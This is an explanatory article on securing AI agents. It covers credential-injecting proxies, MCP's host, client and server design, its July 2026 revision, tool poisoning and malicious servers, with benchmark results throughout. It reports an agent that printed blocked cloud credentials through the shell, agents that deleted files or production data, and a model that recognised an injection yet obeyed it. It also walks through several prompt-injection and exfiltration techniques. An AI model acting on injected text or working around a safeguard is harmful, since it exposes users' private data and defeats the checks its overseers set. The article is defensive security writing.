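# Keeping credentials and network access away from AI models: tool servers, proxies and sandboxes

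## Why keep credentials and network access away from the model?

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions it requests. People use agents to search mail, edit code, query databases and change records. Most of these actions need a network connection to a service and a credential, which is a secret, such as an API key or access token, that makes the service accept a request. The quickest way to build an agent is to save the credential in a file on the machine where the agent works and leave that machine connected to the internet, which gives the model access to both the credential and the network.

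Other designs give the model only a described list of operations and leave the credential and the connection with a separate program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, can present such a list. A credential-injecting proxy can keep the real key from the model by adding it to a request after the request has left the agent's restricted environment. These designs take work to set up and sometimes inconvenience the user. Whether they are worth it depends on what can go wrong without them, which in turn depends on how a model takes actions.

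### The tool-call loop

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract between the model and the application, in which the model outputs a structured request and other code runs it.

1. The host (the application that runs the model) sends the model the user's request along with a description of each tool: its name, what it does and what arguments it takes.
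2. The model generates text. This is either an answer for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, such as `read_issue` with the number 12.
3. The host parses the tool call. It can pass the call on, refuse it, or ask the user first.
4. Ordinary software executes the operation. If the service demands a key, this software presents it, and this software opens the connection.
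5. The host adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model writes an answer where it could have written another call.

OpenAI also describes five steps, divided slightly differently, and has the application execute the code. The machine in step 4 may belong to someone other than the developer. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure.

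Only step 4 requires the credential. The model can choose `read_issue` and use the result without it, so keeping the credential out of the context (the text the model works from) doesn't interfere with the task.

Most coding agents have a command shell as one of their tools. The model still only writes text, but the shell runs that text as a program, with access to the machine's files and network connections. A single command can then read a key saved on that machine into the model's context.

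### An invented attack, and what it needs

Suppose a company's coding assistant holds a token that lets it read and write 40 repositories, some of them private, on the service that stores the company's code. A repository is one project's files and their history. A user asks the assistant to summarize a public issue, which is a bug report that anyone on the internet can file. The stranger who filed this one included a paragraph that browsers don't display, with instructions to fetch a file from a private repository and paste it into a comment under the issue.

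The assistant calls `read_issue`, and the result, including the hidden paragraph, enters the conversation. If the model treats that paragraph as part of its job, its next two calls read the private file and post the comment. The code service accepts both calls because they are well formed and the token authorizes them. Nobody has stolen a password or exploited a bug.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) describes a real exploit much like this one, against GitHub's own MCP server. The server could read issues that an attacker had filed, access private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that leaked the private data. The trifecta is exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and a way to send data out. In the invented case, these are the stranger's issue, the token's access to private repositories, and the permission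 to comment in public, and removing any one of them would stop the theft.

An attacker can extract private data even through a tool that restricts which web addresses the model can visit. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on the web-fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude chat. The tool refused addresses that the model had composed, which stopped the model from leaking private data by writing it into an address. But the tool did follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul's page posed as a login check and offered one link for each letter of the alphabet, so the model spelled out the user's details by choosing links. Paul extracted a name, a home city and an employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

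Network access should also be kept away from the model, because a connection can bring hostile text in and take private data out. A request that looks like reading can do both. In the invented case, the comment goes to the same service that the assistant has to contact to do its job, so blocking every other destination would not have stopped it.

Willison's three ingredients are what an attacker needs to steal data, but sabotage requires less. If the hidden paragraph had asked the assistant to overwrite the main branch of all 40 repositories, the attacker would have needed only a model that reads strangers' text and a token with write access. The attack wouldn't have required private data or a way to send data out.

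### Why the model cannot be the only guard

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction from its user. Willison named it after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone coaxes a model into embarrassing its maker. Prompt injection usually harms the user, even though the user did nothing unusual.

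Prompt injection works because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the fetched issue all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and models do not reliably weigh instructions by their source. Training a model to ignore every instruction in the text it reads would make it unable to do ordinary work. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has to take direction from tool documentation, and that an agent asked to summarize one issue may reasonably also summarize another that the first depends on. An attack differs from these cases in who wrote the text and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about who wrote it.

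In systems security, a trusted computing base is the part of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Engineers try to keep it small and deterministic. An agent that relies on the model's judgment for security puts a probabilistic component in that base. A check that refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time is weak against an attacker who can search for the 1% it allows.

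Vendors' evidence suggests that the share of injection attacks that still succeed is much lower than it was. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which software takes over most of the approving of actions from the user, the default in most plans of its coding agent Claude Code. Willison reports that, in test results published with the change, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran the tests using 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen.

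Zero successes in 720 attempts is a strong result, but it doesn't rule out successful attacks. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% (by the rule of three, 3/720). They share 72 scenarios, so they are not independent, and on the most pessimistic count the upper limit is nearer 4% (3/72). A fixed set of scenarios also doesn't show how the model would handle an attacker who adapts. Anthropic commissioned the test, and Willison wants more independent confirmation. His counterexample is a software package whose setup notes say to fetch some model files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper is malicious and sends out everything it can read. The instruction looks like many legitimate ones, and it is hard to see what a model could notice. He concludes that agents should run without access to data or tools that can do harm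 if something triggers them wrongly.

### Older ideas about authority

Programs misusing access on behalf of strangers is an old problem, and most of the useful vocabulary predates language models.

In the standard statement of least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) proposed that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage an error can do. The hypothetical assistant can read and write 40 repositories, although summarizing one public issue only requires permission to read that issue.

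The rule is hard to apply to agents. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that the right list for an agent depends on what the user has just asked it to do. To comment on an issue, the agent needs write access to one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose that write access.

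Ambient authority is access that a program has merely because of where it runs or which user it runs as. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. On a Unix system, for example, a program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails. The invented assistant has ambient authority too, because the software attaches the same token whichever repository the model names. Each additional tool adds to the agent's authority. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay by the security company Semgrep, notes that an agent connected to files, a database, email and a shell has the authority of all four at all times, so a sentence in an email can set off a shell command.

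Ambient authority makes a program vulnerable to the confused deputy problem, in which the program is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy recounted a "nearly true" incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The Fortran compiler was in a system directory, SYSX, where it kept a file of usage statistics. So that it could write to that file, the operators gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL. The compiler let users choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave BILL as the destination. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

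Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate business there. It could refuse BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state whether it was using its invoker's authority or its own, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart.

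His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorizes its use. Saltzer and Schroeder call it an unforgeable ticket. The operators hand the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user hands it one for the output file. The user has no capability for BILL to hand over, so typing its name accomplishes nothing. The idea was not new in 1988. Miller and colleagues count Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 supervisor among the systems built on it. In that design, a computation could access only the objects on its own list of capabilities.

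Capabilities solve only part of the problem for agents. Hardy's compiler was correct code that had no way to specify which authority it meant to use, whereas a misled model can specify an authority and still choose the wrong one. If an assistant holds one capability for a private repository and another for posting public comments, it can read private data with the first and post it with the second, correctly specifying the capability each time. The way to prevent this leak is to withhold the private repository's capability from an assistant whose job is a single public issue.

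An ordinary access token also lacks a protection that most capability systems provide. These systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a program cannot write a capability out as text and send it somewhere. Miller and colleagues describe an exception, "password capability" systems, in which a capability is a string of bits that can by default go anywhere data can. An access token is such a string, and anyone who presents it gets access. Once the token is in the model's context, any channel that carries the model's text can carry the token.

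The word "capability" also has other meanings. In everyday use, it means something a model is able to do. In MCP, "capabilities" are lists of the features that each end of a connection supports, and these lists don't authorize anything. In POSIX, the family of standards behind Unix-like systems, capabilities are a fixed set of administrative powers that a process can have. CAP_CHOWN, for example, is the power to change the owner of any file on the machine, not a reference to one particular file.

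### Three threats

A misled model is the threat in the invented case. The user is honest, the tools work, and text from outside steers the calls.

A model can also make mistakes or exceed its instructions without an attacker being involved. Willison treats this as a separate safety problem and gives the examples of deleting the wrong files and clearing a production database. Asking a person to approve each action is a weak defence. In a study that Anthropic published with the auto mode announcement, 1,053 paid testers each saw a clearly dangerous command in place of one permission prompt, and only 13.6% refused it. By Anthropic's count, auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands, so other safeguards would be needed to stop the remaining 11%.

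An attacker's instructions can combine with a model's own workarounds. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's coding environment, with instructions in one-pixel type on a web page. The instructions told the model to collect the cloud credentials in a local settings file. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to that file. The model got around this on its own by printing the file from the shell, which had no such rule.

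The remaining threat is a malicious or faulty server. A capability server (MCP just says "server") is a program that holds access to a resource and offers the model fixed operations on it. It can return false results or misuse its credential, and keeping that credential from the model prevents neither. It may also cause the model to call tools for other resources, without calling them itself. Semgrep describes a sequence, permitted by the MCP specification, in which a remote server asks the user's application to run the model on a prompt the server wrote, the application approves the request automatically, and the model's output includes calls to other tools on the user's machine.

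### Hiding a credential and limiting its use

A model can misuse a credential it cannot see. In Hardy's story, the user never held the compiler's license and had no way to copy it, but the billing file was still lost. Similarly, the hidden paragraph in the invented issue contains a request for a file, which the assistant can fetch without seeing the token.

Keeping a credential secret from the model limits what an attacker can do with it. An attacker who obtains the token can use it from another machine, a week later, for purposes the agent's tools never offered, while one who can only steer the agent has to work through those tools while the agent is running. Limits on how the credential can be used help even when secrecy fails. After the Antigravity attack, Willison advised assuming that coding agents can see credentials and tying those credentials to non-production accounts with strict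 spending limits.

| | Token reads and writes 40 repositories | Token reads one public issue |
|---|---|---|
| Model can see the token | The attacker gets private code now, and can take the token and return later | The attacker may get the token, which opens an issue that was already public |
| Another program holds the token | The attacker still gets private code, while the agent runs | The attacker gets a bad summary |

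The same distinction applies to the network. Moving the connection to a separate program limits nothing if that program will fetch any address the model gives it, because the model can still write private data into the address. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says injected text can still appear in what ChatGPT processes and distort its answers.

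## How does the Model Context Protocol divide work between host, client and server?

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024. According to the protocol's blog, Anthropic donated it in late 2025 to the newly formed Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so that no single vendor would govern it.

MCP standardizes the messages between an application that runs a model and a server that offers tools, so one server for a code-hosting service can work with many applications. Developers download its official libraries close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. The current version of the specification, 2026-07-28, is named after its release date.

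### The roles

Claude Code and the editor Visual Studio Code are hosts. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the specification, assigns most of the work to the host. The host connects the model to everything else, decides which servers to use, obtains the user's consent and enforces security policy. It also keeps the conversation history and combines what the servers return.

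For each server, the host creates a client, a component that talks only to that server. If Visual Studio Code connects to the error-tracking service Sentry and to a server for local files, it creates two clients. Both are parts of the same host program, so how well they are separated depends on the host's code.

Besides tools, a server can offer "resources", which are data such as file contents or a database schema, and "prompts", which are templates for requests to the model.

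The split is deliberately uneven. The host handles the complicated parts because one of the protocol's design principles is that servers should be extremely easy to build. This has helped produce many servers. Anthropic's directory lists over 950, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Relying on the host also means that a carelessly built one undermines every server connected to it.

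Another principle is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. Each server should receive only the information it needs, while the full history stays with the host. For example, a weather server should receive the city and the date, but not the user's reason for asking, such as a hospital appointment.

### One tool call, from discovery to result

Suppose the invented coding assistant uses a remote server for the code-hosting service, and the user asks for a summary of issue 12.

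The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. It can send an optional `server/discover` request first to learn which versions and features the server supports. The server receives the protocol version, the features that the client supports and usually the name of the client application, but nothing from the conversation. It returns a name, a description and a schema (a formal definition of the arguments) for each tool. The list can depend on the client's authorization, so a server can leave out its write tools when the client's token only permits reading.

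The host then combines the names, descriptions and schemas of all its servers' tools into one list and gives that list to the model along with the user's request. If two servers both offer a tool called `search`, the host has to distinguish them, for example by adding a prefix to each name. Otherwise it could send one server the arguments meant for the other. The model then writes the tool name `read_issue` and the arguments. This call goes to the host first, and if the host or the user refuses it, the server never receives it.

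If the call goes ahead, the client sends the server this message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_issue",
    "arguments": { "repo": "acme/website", "number": 12 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The model supplied only the tool's name and the arguments, and the client added the rest. The server can read the whole message but not the user's question, the other servers' tools or anything those servers have returned.

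This call can require two credentials. The first lets the client use the MCP server. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* notes that the host application holds this credential when MCP uses OAuth, a standard for granting one program limited access to another. The client sends it in an HTTP header, separately from the message that contains the model's arguments. The second, the service credential, lets the MCP server use the code-hosting service. The MCP server holds it, and neither the host nor the model needs a copy.

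The server checks the arguments, presents the service credential and fetches the issue. The host and the model cannot see this exchange, so they cannot confirm that the server did what its tool description promised. The server then replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Issue 12: Login button missing on phones..." }
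    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds the text to the conversation and runs the model again. The model can now see whatever the server returned, including the stranger's hidden paragraph. It would also see the service credential if the server included it in a result. A badly written server could do this by copying a failed request, including the key, into an error message, and the specification recommends that clients pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct its call. The protocol lets the server use the credential without sharing it, but the server's code has to keep it out of the results.

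### Rules that the messages enforce and rules that they cannot

The specification follows internet standards in using MUST for an absolute requirement and SHOULD for a recommendation that an implementer can ignore for a good reason. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026), a study of security flaws that arise from this distinction, describes MCP as having a minimal core of unconditional requirements and many optional or conditional clauses. This flexibility keeps the protocol compatible with many kinds of agent.

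The message format itself provides some security. A `tools/call` request has no field for the conversation history, so a server receives the history only if someone puts it in an argument. Other rules depend on one side's behaviour, which the other side often can't check. Most of these rules are in the Model Context Protocol's chapter on tools, *Tools* (2026).

| Rule | Strength | Can the other side check it from the messages? |
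|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers and message body name the same operation | MUST | Yes, the server rejects a mismatch |
| Server validates inputs, controls access, limits the rate of calls and sanitizes outputs | MUST | Only partly, by testing the server |
| Client distrusts a server's labels for its own tools, such as "read-only", unless it trusts the server | MUST | No |
| A person can refuse any tool call | SHOULD | No |
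| Client shows the user the arguments before sending them | SHOULD | No |
| Client checks results before giving them to the model | SHOULD | No |

A host that approves every call automatically can send the same messages as a host that asks the user each time. A buyer therefore can't tell from a product's support for MCP whether anyone has to consent to its actions. The tools chapter describes tools as "model-controlled" and states that the protocol does not mandate any particular way for users to interact with them.

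Following the recommendations also gives limited protection. Showing arguments to the user is meant to catch private data on its way out, but this works only if the user reads them. Anthropic's study of permission prompts suggests that many users won't.

### How data gets from one server to another

The isolation rule limits what a server can read directly, but the model can read what every server returns and writes the arguments every server receives.

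Suppose the coding assistant is also connected to a chat server, and the user asks it to summarize issue 12 and post the summary in a channel that customers can read. The hidden paragraph in the issue contains an instruction to include a file from a private repository. The model follows it, calling `read_file` on the code server and copying the contents into the `text` argument of `post_message`. The chat server receives the private file's contents and posts them in the customer channel.

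Each client in this example communicated only with its own server. Neither server read the conversation or connected to the other. The private file still reached customers because its contents passed from one server to the other through the model's context.

In the GitHub attack that Willison described, one server provided the untrusted text, the private data and a way to send that data to the attacker. When a host connects several servers, each can provide just one of these, so a reviewer who examines the servers separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

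A host cannot simply block data from passing between servers. The user in the example wanted a summary to go from the code server to the chat server, and the ability to combine servers is another of MCP's design principles. The host must therefore decide which data can go where. The architecture chapter makes the host responsible for interactions between servers, but the protocol gives it no method for controlling them. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* says that MCP does not dictate how applications use models or manage the context they receive, and its sample host code adds each tool result to the conversation without any check.

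A host could ask the user before it sends one server's data to another, or open a separate conversation for servers that hold private data. Both options make the agent less convenient, and the second would prevent it from doing tasks that need both servers.

### Local and remote servers

A host can start a server as a program on the user's machine. The two usually exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio), the text streams that an operating system gives every program. Such a local server typically serves one client. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, receives each message as a web request over a transport called Streamable HTTP, and typically serves many clients.

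Operating systems normally give a program the permissions of the user who started it. A local server whose only tool looks up the weather can therefore read the user's documents and saved keys and send them over the network. The server's tool list only limits what the model can request. Running the server in a sandbox would limit what its code can do, but the stdio transport doesn't provide a sandbox.

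A local server also needs its service credential on the user's machine, often in a settings file or an environment variable that the host sets. If the agent has a shell on the same machine, the model may be able to print the settings file, much as Antigravity's model did in PromptArmor's attack. Keeping a key inside a local server protects it from a model that has only that server's tools, but much less from one that can also run commands.

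A remote server cannot read the user's files unless someone sends them to it. Its service credential is on another machine, out of reach of the agent's shell. However, the operator receives every argument the model writes and can change the server's code without the user noticing. Many people share the server, so they also rely on the operator to keep their data separate.

Anyone who can reach a remote server can try to call it. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites a Censys scan that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April 2026. He adds that the protocol requires no authentication by default, though the scan figure doesn't show how many of these services lacked it. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* chapter (2026) recommends authentication for all connections but doesn't require it. A company can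 also keep its servers off the public internet. Anthropic's "MCP tunnels", which are in research preview, connect Claude to servers inside a private network without giving them a public address.

Some local servers use HTTP instead of stdio, which exposes them to requests from web pages. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a malicious site switches its domain name to the network address of the user's machine, so the user's browser sends the page's requests to the local server. The specification requires servers to check the Origin header, where the browser identifies the site a request came from, and recommends that local servers accept connections only from the same machine.

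### The revision of July 2026

In earlier versions, a client calling a tool over HTTP began with a handshake in which it sent an `initialize` request, and the server could reply with a session identifier for the client to attach to every later request. With sessions, operators who ran several copies of a server had to send each client back to the copy that had issued its session, or give all the copies a shared record of sessions.

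According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), version 2026-07-28 removes the handshake and the protocol's sessions. Each request now contains the protocol version and the features the client supports (the `_meta` part of the example), so any copy of the server can answer it. If a server has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, it returns an identifier that the model passes back as an argument.

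#### Operation names in headers

Requests over HTTP now repeat the operation's name in their headers. The call to read issue 12 has the headers `Mcp-Method: tools/call` and `Mcp-Name: read_issue`. A gateway is a program between agents and servers that can filter, log or refuse tool calls. It can use these headers to allow `read_issue` and refuse `post_comment` without parsing the message body.

A server can also mark arguments for clients to copy into headers, a feature that the Agentic AI Foundation blog calls underrated. If the code server marked its `repo` argument, a gateway could refuse any call that reads a private repository, which would stop the theft in the invented case. This works only if the server's author marks the right arguments. The specification advises authors not to mark passwords, keys or personal data, because every program that handles the request can read its headers.

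A gateway's decision is only useful if the server acts on the same tool name that the gateway read. Otherwise a caller could put `read_issue` in the header and `post_comment` in the body. The final specification requires the server to reject a request with this mismatch. A misled model cannot create the mismatch through ordinary tool calls, because the client writes the headers. But a hostile client could, and so could an agent whose shell lets it send its own web requests.

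Many servers and clients will keep using older versions, which don't have this check. The specification recommends that a gateway enforcing policy through headers refuse requests that specify an older version or no version. Such a gateway also can't check messages to a local server that uses stdio, because stdio messages have no HTTP headers.

#### Requests from servers

A server sometimes needs information from the user partway through a call. Earlier versions of the protocol let the server send its own requests to the client over an open connection. Now the server can only respond when the client calls it, so it returns a result of type `input_required` that lists what it needs, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. The Model Context Protocol post on the May release candidate spells this type `inputRequired`, so code copied from its example will not match the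 final specification.

Servers can use the mechanism to ask the user for confirmation. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase suggests doing this before creating a new project, to confirm its cost, or before running a query that deletes data.

The maintainers wanted every prompt a user sees to trace back to something the user or their agent started. But the agent may have started it because of injected text, so a user who sees a confirmation prompt still has to consider whether they wanted the action.

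#### Roots and sampling

The revision deprecates two features that involved the host more closely in a server's work. One of them, roots, let a host tell a server which directories to work in. Developers should now pass that information through tool arguments or the server's configuration. Roots never confined a local server running with the user's permissions, because the operating system still let the server read other directories.

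Semgrep's attack sequence uses sampling, a feature that lets a server ask the host to run its model on a prompt the server wrote. Sampling also had an `allServers` option, which let a server ask the host to add context from all its connected servers to the prompt. This option is hard to reconcile with the rule that servers should not see into one another, and the revision formally deprecates it too.

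Servers that need a model should now contact a model provider directly, so their developers will need their own API keys and to pay for usage. Roots and sampling will continue to work for at least twelve months. A host that automatically approves sampling requests remains vulnerable to Semgrep's attack until it changes that policy or drops the feature.

### Who does the security work now?

In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri criticize the revision for leaving critical security boundaries entirely up to the developers who build servers. The three work for Akamai, which sells security products for MCP, and they wrote before the final release. They also credit the revision with preventing attackers from impersonating users by stealing session identifiers, which no longer exist, and preventing compromised servers from interrupting users with unexpected prompts.

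They are more worried about what replaces the session. When a server pauses a task to wait for an answer, it can give the client a record of the task's progress, which the client sends back later. If the server doesn't check, an attacker who alters that record or guesses the identifier of someone else's task may be able to take over the task. The specification warns developers to verify these records but doesn't set a standard way to do so.

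Some of their other examples depend on mistakes that any web service could make. They point out that a client can write anything in `_meta`, including a claim to be an administrator, but this only works if the server accepts callers' claims about who they are without checking them. Their attack using conflicting headers and bodies only works if the server skips the mandatory comparison or uses an older version.

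Kale, who has spent two years building agent systems with MCP, argues that companies now have to inspect every call, whereas before they could concentrate on the start of a session. The new headers make that inspection easier for a gateway. His stronger objection is that the identifiers replacing sessions are text in the conversation, so an attacker may be able to obtain or plant one through prompt injection. The tools chapter advises servers that authenticate their callers to check a caller's authorization whenever they present such an identifier, which would make a stolen one useless to an unauthorized caller. But the specification labels this advice non-normative, so servers can comply without following it. The binding rule is the more general one that servers must have proper access controls.

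The Model Context Protocol proposal to remove the handshake argues that requiring servers to remember earlier requests made them harder to scale, less reliable and more complicated to build. The release announcement calls the change one of the features developers requested most. The maintainers also think visible identifiers work better than hidden sessions, because the model can reason about the identifiers and pass them from one tool to another.

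Implementers were already responsible for much of the security work before July. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), a separate document for developers, server operators and security professionals, contained the previous version's guidance on attacks. The largest change is in how servers keep track of users' work. Previously, a session identifier travelled in an HTTP header, where the model had no need to see it. Its replacement passes through the model's context, and developers who relied on sessions to keep users' work separate must now write a check for this into the server.

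## What happens when a server or its tool descriptions are malicious?

In the attacks described so far, a stranger's text reached the model through an honest server. An attacker who runs a server can write to the model directly, because the host adds the server's tool descriptions to the model's context. The model uses a description as documentation for when to call the tool and what to put in the arguments, but the description is untrusted input to the host, since whoever runs the server can write anything in it.

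Suppose a user of the invented coding assistant adds a server whose only tool, `count_words`, counts the words in a text. The tool's description also includes an instruction to pass the repository's settings file to `count_words` before posting any comment, supposedly to get the formatting right. When the user later asks for a comment on issue 12, the model reads the file with `read_file` on the code server and passes its contents to `count_words`. The word-counting server thus receives the file without having a credential for the repositories.

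This form of prompt injection is called tool poisoning. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated it in April 2025 against Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor (Shaikh and Montaruli, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026). The attack can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool. For example, a description can contain a rule that all outgoing email must go through a certain address, and the model then changes the recipient when it uses a legitimate server to send email.

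Text that works as an injection in a tool's result often fails in a description. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved attack texts from an older benchmark into tool descriptions, and almost none of them worked. Those texts contained only a harmful command. The descriptions that worked also specified when to carry out the command and gave a plausible reason for it, such as a security check.

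### Changes after approval

A host can ask the user to approve a server's tools before the model sees them, but the user may not see all of the text. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that instructions written in Unicode characters that most screens don't display were missing from the approval view but present in the text the server sent. Such instructions may get past a reviewer and still not work on a model. Shaikh and Montaruli recorded no successes in 209 runs with invisible or otherwise disguised Unicode text.

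The server can also change a description later, which security researchers call a "rug pull". The client requests the tool list again, and the server returns the same tool with different text. The Unicode study reproduced this with a server built on a reference MCP library. The second listing changed the description of a tool that lists directories after the user had approved the harmless version, and no protocol message signalled the change. A host can detect this by comparing the two listings, but Shaikh and Montaruli found no such comparison in any of the agent frameworks they examined. (A framework is a library that developers use to build agents.)

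A malicious server can also give its tool the same or nearly the same name as a legitimate server's tool, so that the model calls the wrong one. Fourteen of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 attack scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name. The framework Pydantic AI blocked all fourteen because it does not allow two tools to be registered with the same name.

### How often do these attacks work?

The measurements differ in which models they cover and in what counts as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues added poisoned tools to the tool lists of real servers and recorded the call each model wrote in response to an ordinary request. A harmful call counted as a success even if it did not run. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran real tools and then inspected the agent's workspace for damage, such as a changed file. Shaikh and Montaruli connected each agent to a benign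 server and a malicious one, planted a secret in a shared folder, and logged the requests that reached a web address standing in for the attacker's.

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and tools | 45 real servers, 353 tools | 25 servers, 304 harmless tools, 405 attack tools | One honest server with five tools, one malicious server |
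| Models | 20 settings, including o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet | 18, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Amazon Nova Pro |
| Attacks | More than 1,300 cases | 2,000 cases of 12 types | 45 scenarios, each tried across 12 set-ups |
| What counts as success | The model writes the harmful call | The workspace shows the harm | The agent sends the call, or the attacker's address receives a request |
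| Average success rate | 36.5% | 40.4% | 22.9% |
| Lowest and highest model | 5.1% and 72.8% | 19.7% and 60.9% | 0.4% and 49.7% |

The average from MCP Security Bench combines very different attacks. Instructions hidden in a tool description succeeded in 20.2% of cases. The most successful attack, at 76.5%, used a tool with an unnecessary parameter. In the benchmark's example, a tool for looking up national parks has a parameter for the name of the language model, which would be a minor leak. GPT-5 filled in such parameters in almost 99% of cases, but it followed a tool result made to look like a message from the user in only 0.3%.

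Both 2025 benchmarks found that more capable models tended to be more vulnerable. In MCPTox, turning on step-by-step reasoning in the model Qwen3-8B raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. This is partly because an attack only works if the model can use tools competently. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest attack success rate in MCP Security Bench, but it completed only 34% of its users' tasks.

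Newer results fit that pattern less well. In Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 tests, attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 12.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.8 refused in 223 of 530 runs, citing the poisoned description, whereas no model in MCPTox refused more than 3% of the attacks. But newer models are not always safer. Attacks succeeded twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2 (43.7% and 21.6%). In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection but still carried out the instruction.

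Comparing failure rates across benchmarks is risky. DeepSeek-R1 failed 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in the 2026 tests, but differences in the attacks and the scoring could account for much of that gap. The 2026 tests also based their scenarios on published techniques, so the newer models may have been trained on similar attacks, and a new attack might succeed more often.

Most of the 2,113 successful attacks in the 2026 tests also fell short of complete theft. The planted secret reached the attacker's address in 255 of them, about 2.8% of all scored runs. That figure probably understates the danger, because in another 1,067 cases the agent called a tool on the malicious server itself. The server in the tests only recorded the call, but a real attacker would have received whatever the model had put in the arguments.

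### Does MCP make it worse?

Tools that a developer connects directly to an agent could pose the same problem. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to isolate MCP's contribution by running the same kinds of attack through MCP and through direct function calls. They used 847 scenarios, five servers and three models that were already old when the analysis appeared in January 2026: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time through MCP and 26.4% of the time without it.

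The largest difference was in attacks that spread from one server to another, which succeeded 61.3% of the time through MCP and 19.7% without it. Adding servers raised the success rate of attacks from 47.8% with a single compromised server to 78.3% with one compromised server among five. Telling the model in the system prompt not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered the cross-server rate only to 47.2%.

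These figures are hard to apply to current products because the analysis covers the specification as of December 2024, and some of its attacks use sampling, which the July 2026 revision deprecates. However, the revision still leaves the host to control data passing between servers, so the cross-server problem remains.

### Local servers as installed software

A malicious local server has the user's own access to files and the network unless something confines it, so it can do harm without misleading the model.

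Microsoft rejected a report from Shaikh and Montaruli about its agent framework AutoGen, replying that the attacker must already control the MCP server and that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. This answer is reasonable for an unconfined local server, because an attacker who controls one gains little from poisoning its tool descriptions. It is weaker for a remote or sandboxed server, where a poisoned description can give the attacker access to files that the server's own code cannot reach.

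Users often install local servers with little checking. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% involved running code directly from a GitHub address without verifying its integrity. Attackers can also register a package under a slightly misspelled name, such as `mcp-server-filesytem`.

In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported a malicious package named `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package let an agent send mail through the email service Postmark, and its first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added code that blind-copied every email to an outside address. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

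The server's code made the extra copy, so the attack didn't require prompt injection. The agent could send exactly the email its user wanted, to the right recipient. Even a user who read every tool call before approving it would have seen nothing wrong.

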